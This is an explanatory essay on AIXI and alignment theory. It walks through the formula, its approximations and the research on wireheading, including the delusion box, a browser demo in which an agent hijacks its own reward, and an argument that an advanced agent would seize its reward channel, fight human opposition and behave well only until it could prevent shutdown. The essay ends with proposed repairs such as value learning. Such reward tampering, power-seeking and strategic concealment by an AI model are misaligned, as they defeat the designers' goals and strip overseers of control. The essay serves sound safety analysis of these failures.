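# AIXI as a model for AI alignment, and which of its safety lessons still hold

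## AIXI, and the difference between a design and a tool of analysis

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world and considers every computable hypothesis about it. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses that its experience has not ruled out. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for that average. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In the abstract, he claimed "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but conceded that no computer can run it.

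AIXI has since been used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Hutter specified the agent so completely that researchers can prove theorems about what it would do, such as whether it would tamper with its own reward or resist a shutdown. Hardly anyone expects a company to build AIXI. Companies train neural networks, and it is far from obvious that theorems about AIXI also hold for those networks. How much this matters depends largely on what an author uses AIXI for, and authors have used it for quite different purposes.

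### Actions, percepts and an unknown environment

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$. The reward may be sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. The agent is assumed to be separate from its environment and to interact with it only through actions and percepts, an assumption that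 later drew heavy criticism.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent can see everything relevant, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), drops these assumptions and requires only that some program could compute the environment. In this setting, a robot can drive off a cliff and be unable to learn from the mistake.

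If the agent knew the true environment, it would only have to plan. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives the optimal policy for that case and finds "nothing remarkable" in it. The hard part is that the agent does not know the environment, and unlimited computing power does not solve this. Hutter observes that enough computation makes chess trivial but not driving a car, because even stating the driving problem mathematically is a challenge. He offered AIXI as a mathematical statement of the problem of AI as a whole.

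### Programs as hypotheses

Ray Solomonoff worked out the corresponding theory for passive prediction in the 1960s, and Hutter extended it to agents that act. Each hypothesis is a computer program, run on a fixed universal Turing machine $U$, which is a computer that can run any program. When $U$ runs a program $q$ with the agent's actions as input, its output is the percepts that $q$ predicts. Solomonoff's prior gives $q$ the starting weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits.

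Each additional bit halves a program's starting weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, but no program starts at zero. Hutter traces the inclusion of every program to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and the preference for short programs to William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest hypothesis. The choice of $U$ determines which programs count as short and can change AIXI's behaviour a great deal.

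Beliefs then change by Bayes's rule. When a percept arrives, multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it gave to that percept, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. A deterministic program gave the percept a probability of either 1 or 0, so it survives or drops out for good. AIXI has no other way of learning. For environments that involve chance, the weighted average reads as follows in the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*:

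$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of environments under consideration, $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of the environment $\nu$, and $e_{1:t}$ are the percepts that follow the actions $a_{1:t}$. When $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment, ξ is the universal mixture. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1, because some programs run forever without printing another percept and their weight goes to no percept. A probability rule with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure.

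### The formula

Hutter's one-line definition puts the prediction and the planning together. With $e_i$ for the whole percept of cycle $i$, observation and reward, it reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[ \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Some of those percepts have already occurred, so a program whose output doesn't match them contributes nothing. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's lifetime, cycle $m$. To its left, maximizing over actions alternates with summing over percepts, because the agent can choose its actions but can only average over the percepts that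 might follow. These steps alternate in time order because a later action may depend on an earlier percept. A chess program searches its tree of moves in much the same way, except that it plans against a hostile opponent where AIXI averages over percepts. The leftmost "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan.

Hutter calls the theory complete, meaning that choosing $U$, the lifetime and the sets of possible actions and percepts fully specifies the expression. Leike found a small error in the nested form. If a program outputs a reward and then stops printing before cycle $m$, the last sum leaves out both the program and its reward, so the formula does not quite maximize expected reward. Leike corrects this by defining value recursively, one step at a time, and regards it as a minor technical change.

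Many later authors also replace the fixed lifetime with discounting, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An endless stream of rewards then has a finite total, and near rewards count for more than distant ones. In this version, Kim and Lee define AIXI simply as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ.

### A small example

In a simplified example, an agent has two buttons, left and right, and a lifetime of two cycles. Each percept is just a reward of 0 or 1. The agent considers only three programs, while the real AIXI would consider infinitely many.

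| Program | Length | Prediction | Weight at the start | Share at the start | Share after left pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | Left always pays 1, right never pays | 1/8 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | Right always pays 1, left never pays | 1/16 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| C | 6 bits | Left pays 1 in cycle 2 only, right never pays | 1/64 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

Suppose the agent starts with left. If A is true, which has probability 8/13, it collects 1 in each cycle. If A is false, it gets 0, switches to right, and collects 1 in the second cycle if B is true, which has probability 4/13. The expected total is 16/13 + 4/13 = 20/13, or about 1.54. If the agent starts with right instead, it collects 2 in all if B is true. If B is false, it gets 0, but that result rules out B, and left gives 1 in the second cycle under both A and C, so it switches to left and collects 1. The expected total is 8/13 +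 9/13 = 17/13, or about 1.31, so AIXI starts with left.

If the reward is 0, program A drops out. B and C keep their weights of 1/16 and 1/64, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5. The expected reward is now 4/5 for pressing right and 1/5 for pressing left, so AIXI presses right.

Choosing right first would have guaranteed the agent a reward in the second cycle, whichever program was true. The formula already includes this benefit of information, without a separate rule for curiosity, but here the benefit is too small to make up for the lower odds of a reward in the first cycle. If the long program C is the true one, AIXI gets no reward at all. The definition guarantees only that AIXI acts optimally by its own weights.

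### Incomputability and approximations

Three programs are easy to check by hand, but the full sum can't be computed, because a program's contribution depends on whether it will ever print its next percept, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "limit computable", which would mean that a computer could produce a series of guesses at the next action that eventually settles on the right one. Leike proved that AIXI is not limit computable. However, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and so never has to resolve a near tie, is limit computable.

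Hutter's early substitute, AIXI*tl*, searches among policies whose programs have at most *l* bits and run within time *t*, and uses an automatic theorem prover to find the one with the best provable performance. Its computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Even for a tiny program of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Leike also points out that AIXI*tl* does not converge to AIXI.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues produced a version of AIXI that runs on real machines. They replaced the class of all programs with context trees, simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. They also replaced exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the possible futures. Their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in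 2012 that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other arcade games of the 1980s in the same way. He thought this was feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

DQN, a neural network from Google DeepMind that owed little to AIXI, soon made a good start on that list. It reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. In 2016 Leike wrote that neural networks "easily outperformed" the AIXI approximations.

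Work on the theory has continued. In 2026, Kim and Lee introduced AIQI, an agent that keeps no model of its environment and does no planning. It predicts its future reward for each available action directly from its history, takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random to explore. Most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free like this, but every earlier universal agent with an optimality proof relied on an explicit model. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within ε of the best achievable. The proof requires that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards under its own policy, which is an awkward condition because the policy depends on those hypotheses.

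Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, the three-card poker game and a four-by-four grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time. The comparison favours it somewhat, because to keep the runs manageable they shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's lifetime on all the tasks and reduced its planning on the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The grid is also a modest test, since MC-AIXI-CTW had played Pac-Man fifteen years earlier.

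### Three uses of the same agent

One can treat AIXI as a **design**. On this view, it behaves as an intelligent machine should, and engineers ought to look for computable algorithms that come as close to it as possible. In 2012 Hutter described this top-down method as one that would "start from a general principle and derive effective approximations". Someone could refute this view by showing that AIXI's behaviour is undesirable or that engineers get further by another route. Results since DQN make the second objection hard to answer, and Leike, who knew the theory well, concluded that AIXI is a "descriptive rather than prescriptive model".

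Researchers can also use AIXI as a **tool of analysis**, to prove that any agent with a certain property will act in a certain way in a certain situation. The property is usually that the agent maximizes expected reward and learns about its world as it goes, and AIXI is the cleanest example of such an agent. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) recommends using AIXI this way in safety planning. It argues that testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist, and that somebody should also work out in advance which hazards follow from the mathematical structure of a kind of agent.

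Muehlhauser and Hibbard followed the example of Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, which argued from known physics that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could be written on the head of a pin, decades before the instruments existed. A closer precedent was Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the confinement problem, which used theoretical models to expose a security weakness that later research could address. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accepted that approximating AIXI might be a dead end as a way of building AI, but they thought AIXI was worth studying as the first model of general intelligent behaviour specified fully enough to support formal arguments.

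The comparison with Feynman is slightly too generous to AIXI. Every device obeys the laws of physics, so his conclusion held for whatever machine eventually did the writing. A theorem about AIXI applies only to systems that satisfy its premises, and somebody has to check those premises for each new kind of system. Still, a tool of analysis has to meet a much lower standard than a design, because nobody needs to build AIXI or want to.

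The remaining use of AIXI is to describe the limit that real systems approach. Any sufficiently capable learner comes to resemble AIXI, if we ignore the details of how it learns and computes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent because its hypotheses cover the most general environments, but adds that a bad prior can spoil the agent's performance. Much the same problem with priors had led Leike, nine years earlier, to try to "dispel AIXI's status as the gold standard". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) relies on the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence by adding up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and some algorithms approach it from below and are certain to improve with more computation.

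This is an empirical claim about real systems, and the mathematics gives it only limited support. Some algorithms approach AIXI, but that does not show that the ones in commercial use do. Agents that score just below AIXI can also behave differently from it. Kim and Lee's AIQI, for example, earns nearly as much expected reward as AIXI in the long run when it learns from its own actions. But suppose that both agents must learn from the records of another player, in a game that pays in full only for an unbroken run of one particular move. The other player often begins the run and seldom finishes it. AIQI concludes that the move pays badly and avoids it, while AIXI works out that finishing the run is best.

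A theorem can therefore matter for one of these uses and not for another. Leike's proof that AIXI is not limit computable matters to anyone who treats AIXI as a design, because they cannot build it exactly and can only aim for the ε-versions. It makes little difference to the analyst, whose proofs compare the expected rewards of two actions and seldom require calculating either. Muehlhauser and Hibbard set the original AIXI aside as uncomputable, based their case on finite variants, and argued that the safety results do not depend on infinite computation.

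In a 2012 article, Hutter asked whether an AIXI robot let loose in society would take drugs, by which he meant hack its own reward system. He answered "likely no", since an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run, but he referred the reader to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarize that paper as showing that several kinds of advanced agent would seize control of their own inputs. This result is a serious defect for someone who wants to build AIXI, but a success for someone who uses AIXI for analysis, because it provides a warning about every agent that meets the premises. Someone who takes AIXI as the limit of today's trained systems cannot use the result until there is evidence that those systems maximize reward.

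## Why an agent like AIXI would take over its own reward signal

AIXI's formula doesn't specify where rewards should come from. A designer might intend to reward the agent for clean floors, but AIXI receives its reward as a number in a percept, and some physical device has to produce that number. The device is part of the environment, which AIXI's actions affect. If some sequence of actions would fix the number at its maximum, AIXI evaluates that sequence like any other plan and rates it very highly.

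Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. The agent raises its reward signal by interfering with how the signal is produced or delivered, instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is a broader term for getting a high score by any means the designer did not intend, and it may occur even when the signal works correctly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mentions a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The designers hoped it would explore, but it soon discovers that driving in circles earns the most reward. Better rules for awarding reward would fix this problem, because the robot has not tampered with its reward device. If it had rewired the device to give reward constantly, better rules would not help, because they would no longer determine the reward.

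Wireheading differs from an ordinary mistake, which loses the agent reward. For example, an agent might learn a video game in which the star it must collect always appears at the right edge of the screen. On a new level with the star on the left, it may still run right and collect nothing. A wireheading agent gets a very high reward, but that reward no longer measures anything about the task.

### What people knew before AIXI

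The name "wireheading" comes from experiments reported in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains (Hibbard 2012, *Model-based Utility Functions*). In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that AI agents would try to preserve their utility functions (the rules by which they rate outcomes) and protect them from corruption by other agents. For example, an agent that values clean floors has a reason not to tamper with its own values, since tampering would lead to fewer clean floors. But when the utility function is the reward signal itself, an agent can keep that function intact and still seize the signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in online discussions that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users therefore could not rely on the channel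 to train it.

So the idea predates the formal work on AIXI, which added an agent specified precisely enough to calculate with. A rat's behaviour might be due to a small brain or addiction, and a more intelligent creature might behave differently. AIXI has no cravings, and it plans perfectly given the weights it assigns to possible environments. If it still takes over its reward signal, the fault must lie in what it maximizes.

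### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which contains the task. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and can rewrite the agent's observations. Each action consists of a move in the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, $d$ leaves observations unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have this structure.

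The box stands for anything an intelligent agent might find in practice, such as a way to reprogram the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau think an agent in the real world would probably find something like this, because it would have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings. They then ask which agents would use the box. Their agents all learn and plan as AIXI does, and differ only in what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

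The reward maximizer can program the box to pay the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's credence that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward that it can earn without the box. Hibbard restates the comparison as follows, with both values as averages per step:

$$V_{\text{box}} \;\ge\; P, \qquad V_{\text{no box}} \;\le\; rP + (1-P)$$

Using the box pays 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least $P$. Without the box, the agent earns $r$ in the worlds where the box exists, and at most 1 in the worlds where it does not. The box is certain to win when $P > rP + (1-P)$, which rearranges to

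$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For $r = 0.8$ the threshold is about 0.83. An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches by the time its credence reaches 0.67, while one that earns 0.99 may not switch until its credence reaches 0.99. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but prevents it only if honest work always earns the maximum.

These bounds assume the worst case for using the box, in which honest work earns the full reward of 1 in every world without a box, and trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Under less extreme assumptions, the agent would switch at a lower $P$. For example, if honest work earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls to $P > r$.

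An agent with a fixed goal can also prefer the box, even though it doesn't collect reward. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and the value of that success halves with every step of delay. The agent judges success by its observations, which the box can fake. Suppose honest work would take ten steps, while three steps of faked observations would satisfy the test. Using the box is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and honest work at most $2^{-10}$, so the agent prefers the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. The threshold is this low mainly because the discount is so steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the same agent would need a credence of about 93%.

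The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors while learning an environment $q$ with starting weight $\rho(q)$, because each error eliminates about half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent makes up to about 100 errors while learning it. It makes fewer errors while learning only that the environment contains a box, because the true environment is one of many that contain a box, and their combined weight is larger. Once the agent is convinced that the box exists, it programs the box to produce perfectly predictable observations, such as an endless row of zeros, and makes no further errors.

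Both of these agents blind themselves, because they have to replace their observations of the world with invented ones. The reward maximizer only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the full capacity to reason and to perceive the world. Hutter's argument that the risk of an early death would keep an AIXI robot off drugs does not apply here, because the agents in this part of the paper cannot die. Even if they could, the risk of death would be a reason to tamper carefully, but hardly a reason to abstain. When Ring and Orseau do add mortality, the reward maximizer comes to act like an agent whose only task is to survive. Only the agent that maximizes its knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it would learn little from a box that hides the world.

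Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally, but Hibbard observes that they are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves mostly call them "statements" and "arguments". Hibbard also notes that nothing in them is specific to AIXI. The reward maximizer's calculation contains no program lengths and no universal Turing machine. It works for any prior, and even if the agent replaces its whole mixture of hypotheses with the single most probable one. It does require a high $P$, and Ring and Orseau simply assume that the agent has explored its environment enough to raise its credence as far as necessary.

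### The shortcut in a small maze

A working program shows the same behaviour. John Aslanides, a master's student under Leike and Hutter, wrote AIXIjs, which runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes experiments in which an agent searches a maze of tiles for a dispenser that gives rewards. For the wireheading demo, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent visits this tile, every percept includes a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely store.

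The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it looks for the dispenser. Once the special tile is within six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads for the tile. After it gets there, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent never does anything useful again.

Aslanides built the demo as an illustration, and it would be weak as a test. He calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward, and a reward of $10^{16}$ makes any other outcome unlikely. The agent also heads for the tile before ever visiting it, so its model must already include what the tile does. The agent's behaviour before the tile comes into range is more instructive. During that time it looks for the dispenser exactly as its designer would wish, and nobody could tell from watching it that it would abandon the task at the first opportunity.

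Neither the demo nor the delusion box explains how the agent discovers that it can control its reward. AIXI might not make this discovery, because it sometimes explores too little. Aslanides cites a 2010 result by Orseau that AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it will eventually match the best possible policy. Applying the argument to a real agent therefore requires explaining how the agent would come to suspect that it can control its reward, and why it would try to find out.

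### Two explanations for the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to give that explanation in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter presented its conclusion in an article for general readers, which The Decoder republished, warning that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defended one at a time against the two hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

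In a thought experiment that favors the designer, a magic device measures how good the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has at least two explanations for its past rewards. The "distal" explanation is that reward equals the number on the display, and the "proximal" explanation is that reward equals the number in the camera's image. As long as nothing has come between the display and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so both explanations fit the data perfectly.

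Both explanations gave every past percept the same probability, so by Bayes's rule ordinary experience can never change the odds between them. But they differ on how the agent can get more reward: it has to make the world better if reward comes from the display, whereas it can put a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera if reward comes from what the camera sees.

Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for such cases, because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem. In his thought experiment, the measure is perfect, but the problem still arises because any measure has to reach the agent through some physical channel.

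### Would the agent think about its reward at all?

Cohen's first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess quickly what earns points in each new game, test the guess, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. Cohen accepts that an agent could learn a narrow task without this kind of reasoning, but he thinks much economically valuable work resembles the series of games.

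Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training with rewards need not produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. One of the podcast hosts compared training to breeding. If a breeder keeps choosing the best dog in each litter, the dogs improve at the task, but no dog learns that it is being selected or tries to influence the selection. Turner later specified that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly strengthen whatever behaviour earned more reward. It therefore doesn't cover AIXI, which plans with a model and maximizes reward by definition.

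Cohen replies that an agent facing new games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it "reward". He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could become far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. When someone objects that a chess program only tries to win at chess, he answers that the program is a reward maximizer with an enormous built-in bias towards one theory of where reward comes from.

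The first reply shows only that the agent must learn from the score. An agent can do that and still care about something else, much as a student can use exam marks to decide what to revise without valuing the marks. Such an agent would have no reason to forge its score. The second reply is stronger, but it is a prediction about what training will produce, and no theorem about AIXI can confirm it.

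The hosts also raised human evolution as an objection. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet few people make this their aim, even though sperm banks have room for more donors. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test policies in imagined situations and correct behaviour that fails to maximize reward before those situations arise. He admits that poor or infrequent selection could leave an agent that does not maximize reward in any meaningful sense, but he expects better algorithms to remove this possibility. The objection therefore applies more to crude training methods than to the powerful ones that worry him.

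### When a test is worth its cost

Cohen next assumes that an agent considering both explanations will plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the value of information. An advanced agent could violate this assumption, and Cohen says he has designed one that does. He had to do so deliberately, though, and he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to lead to agents that satisfy the assumption.

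Two further assumptions are that the distal explanation is not vastly more plausible to the agent than the proximal one, and that experiments are cheap. A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. Let $q$ be the agent's credence in the proximal explanation, $T$ the number of cycles it still cares about, and $c$ the reward it gives up to run the test. If control of the signal raises its reward from $r$ to 1 in every remaining cycle, the test is worthwhile when

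$$q\,(1-r)\,T > c$$

If $r = 0.8$, the test means giving up one unit of reward, and the agent's credence is only one in a thousand, then an agent that cares about the next million cycles expects to gain 200 units from the test, before subtracting the unit it gives up. An agent that cares only about the next five cycles expects to gain 0.001 units, which is less than it would give up, so it does not run the test.

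The argument can fail for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a very simple explanation. The proximal explanation would take a much longer program, because it has to include a planet, a computer on it and a person who could be induced to alter the result. Cohen agrees that $q$ would then be so small that the agent would never investigate. It would also struggle to investigate if its only actions were moves on a chessboard. But he thinks the difference shrinks for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and people. Once the agent has such a model, the proximal explanation adds little to its length. Even if that explanation needed ten extra bits, AIXI would still give it roughly the one-in-a-thousand credence of the example above, which is enough for it to investigate.

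One of the hosts suggested covering the camera with false numbers a few times during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen answered that a slightly altered explanation would still fit the evidence, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is somewhat more complicated, so it starts with less weight, and he would like to see whether designers could repeat this until $q$ became negligible. The proposal is interesting because it doesn't change what the agent maximizes. But how far $q$ must fall depends on $T$, and an agent with a very long future would investigate even a remote possibility.

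A short horizon makes an agent less likely to take over its reward signal. Cohen accepts that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards would have little reason to experiment, and that such agents already exist.

If the agent runs the test, it holds a piece of paper with a different number on it between the display and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward input is physically connected to the camera. The agent will then have used sound reasoning to rule out the explanation its designers hoped it would adopt.

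### From tampering to protecting the signal

Cohen's last two assumptions explain how putting a piece of paper in front of a camera, which is harmless by itself, could lead to a catastrophe. He assumes that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably find some way to take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent at any game it can win. Here the opponent is humanity, which competes with the agent for energy that people need to grow food and the agent would use to defend its camera.

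The hosts doubted that the agent would need to go so far, since hacking the memory cell that stores the reward would be much easier. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, ending its supply of reward. An agent that cares about the distant future benefits from the hack only if nobody can undo it. The agent also has no reason to stop when it is fairly safe. If more defences would cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it builds them, because nothing in its objective penalizes using the resources. When one host asked why the agent would not just make itself forget its low rewards, Cohen answered that this would not increase its reward under any explanation consistent with the agent's experience.

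Another host asked whether the proximal explanation mattered, since even an agent devoted to the number on the display might seize power to keep that number high. Cohen agreed that it might, but said the number would then still measure how good the world is. He also gave a more realistic example, in which a person types in how satisfied they are. The person would presumably object to the agent taking over the world. That gives the agent a reason not to do so if it is convinced that its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, but not if it is convinced that its reward depends on the typed number.

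Cohen thinks that other AI systems assigned to keep the agent in check would have the same weakness if they were built on the same principle. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. The hosts proposed giving one system the goal of thwarting another, but he considered this unstable because any small advantage would decide the contest. They also noted that large and capable groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agreed that conquering the world is very hard. He has no proof that an agent could do it, and this part of the argument depends on facts about the world that can't be derived from AIXI's mathematics.

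The argument also implies that weaker agents may give no early warning. When asked, Cohen doubted that somewhat less advanced agents would cause smaller versions of the same problem. An agent that cannot prevent its own shutdown would lose out by tampering openly, so a far-sighted one would refrain. On this account, a weak agent's good behaviour does not show that it would also behave well if it could prevent its shutdown. Short-sighted agents might still give a warning, as the one in AIXIjs does, because they plan only for quick gains.

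### Where AIXI's prior still matters

Although Hutter is one of its authors, the 2022 argument asks for much less than AIXI. The six assumptions differ in how far they depend on AIXI's definition:

| Assumption | For AIXI | For another agent |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of reward | True by definition, since AIXI considers every computable hypothesis | Design or training has to produce this ability |
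| It plans rationally and values information | True by definition | True of any agent that maximizes expected reward over its hypotheses, whatever their weights |
| The proximal explanation is not far less plausible | Depends on the lengths of the two programs | Depends on the agent's own bias towards some explanations |
| Experiments are cheap | Depends on the agent's lifetime and its environment | The same |
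| Some course of action would secure the signal | Depends on the environment | The same |
| It can defeat human opposition | Plausible, given unlimited computation and enough experience | Depends on its capabilities |

AIXI's prior guarantees that both explanations are among the agent's hypotheses, and it sets the odds between them. An agent with a different prior can also meet both conditions, as long as it thinks of the proximal explanation and doesn't dismiss it as absurdly unlikely. Even for AIXI, the odds depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

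The first assumption, that the agent tries to maximize its reward, changes most outside AIXI, because a trained neural network may neither represent its reward nor pursue it. An agent built to maximize reward still has an incentive to take over its reward signal, and the most direct response is to give it something else to maximize.

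## Repairs that change what the agent maximizes

If an agent's utility depended on the state of the world, or on what its designer values, instead of on reward, the reward signal would only be evidence about how to achieve the agent's goal. Forging the signal would not help the agent achieve that goal, and would usually make it harder, because the agent would know less about what to do.

*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares two agents whose owner sometimes says "friendly". A reinforcement learner tries to get the owner to say the word whenever possible. A value learner tries to work out what its owner values, and treats the word as evidence. It may do things that it doesn't expect the owner to call friendly, if the values it has inferred support them. That is welcome if the owner has misjudged the situation, but alarming if the agent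 is wrong about what the owner values.

AIXI's planning works just as well with a quantity other than reward. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, describes another contributor's version, which replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function of the entire sequence of actions and observations. The change helps a little, since a record of the agent's actions can reveal that it tampered with its observations. But somebody still has to write the utility function, and the repairs below differ mainly in who writes it and when.

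### An agent that is unsure what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for updating the probability of each one from its history. It scores a complete history $h$ by averaging over the pool:

$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected score. It still needs a predictor, such as AIXI's mixture, to estimate how likely each history is.

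In a simplified example, a robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot expects 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it waits for the order. It could also play a recording of the owner's voice asking for tea, and then make tea. A recording that the robot chose itself carries no information about what the owner wants, so this plan is also worth 0.5, and the robot prefers to wait.

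That calculation assumes a sensible updating rule. If the rule raises the probability of "tea" whenever the robot hears the word, whatever the source, then the recording is worth as much as a real order. If tea is easier to make than coffee, the robot will play the recording every morning. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied how an agent can steer its own learning towards convenient values like this. He worked out when the problem arises for some types of agent and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

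So Dewey's proposal moves the difficulty into $P(u \mid h)$, which the designer has to supply. If the owner wants water but no utility function in the pool values it, no amount of evidence will help, because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability from zero. The robot will grow more confident in whichever wrong utility function best fits the evidence. If the pool does include a utility function that values water, but with a tiny starting weight, the robot will eventually favor it, but will act on the wrong values until then.

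### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard based his repair on how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and infers that they are reasonably happy. He judges their happiness from a mental model of the dogs built from observations, not from the observations themselves. When he sees false observations in a television film, he assigns them to a make-believe world.

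His agent likewise first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model's internal state:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $q_0$ is the single most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is a possible sequence of that model's internal states. The agent usually cannot be sure which $z$ is correct, so it averages over them.

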